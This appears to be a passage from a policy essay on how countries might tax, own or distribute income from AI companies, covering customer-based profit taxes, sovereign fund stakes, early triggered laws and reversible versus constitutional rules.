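Other countries can tax AI services where people use them. They could also tax a share of company profits based on where the customers are, as the tax expert David Gamage has proposed for American businesses. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $100 billion and a country with no AI companies accounts for 2 percent of its sales. A 20 percent tax on that share of the profit would bring in $400 million, while the country would get nothing under rules that tax profits only where the company is based.

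An AI company could threaten to leave a small country, which would find it hard to do without the company's AI. International agreements can strengthen the country's position, but powerful states can weaken them. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals, but the United States later negotiated exemptions for its own companies.

A country can also buy foreign AI shares, as Norway's fund does, but the poorest countries have little money to invest. They may also struggle to distribute income from AI if they receive any. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, such as a pension or unemployment benefits. Setting up ways to identify and pay people would therefore be useful however much AI changes the economy.

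### Acting early and keeping the rules reversible

Some policies work only if they start early. At 7 percent a year, the $1,000 in a child's account grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,400 in five. Congress also takes years to pass a law, and Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

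Waiting would give governments better evidence. AI's effects on jobs were still fairly muted in 2026, and a tax designed for chatbots might be useless once robots do more of the work. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, also doubts that new institutions are necessary, because countries already support children, pensioners and other people who don't work. This is a good answer to how to pay people, but it is less convincing about who should control the machines, because welfare payments don't change who owns them.

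Governments can take partial steps now. They can pass laws that take effect only if, say, the labour share of income falls below 50 percent. They can also buy a small stake in AI companies, which would gain value if AI transformed the economy. Both would be harder to do after most people had lost their bargaining power.

The same worry leads some people to want permanent rules, so that a later government can't cut off those who depend on it. But any mistakes in those rules would be permanent too. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's fund, but politicians decide how much to pay out. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment roughly in half.

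A country could similarly put every citizen's right to a share of AI income in its constitution and leave the amount to ordinary law. By contrast, it could let powers granted to AI expire after five years unless the legislature voted to renew them, so that control would return to people if legislators were too divided or distracted to act.
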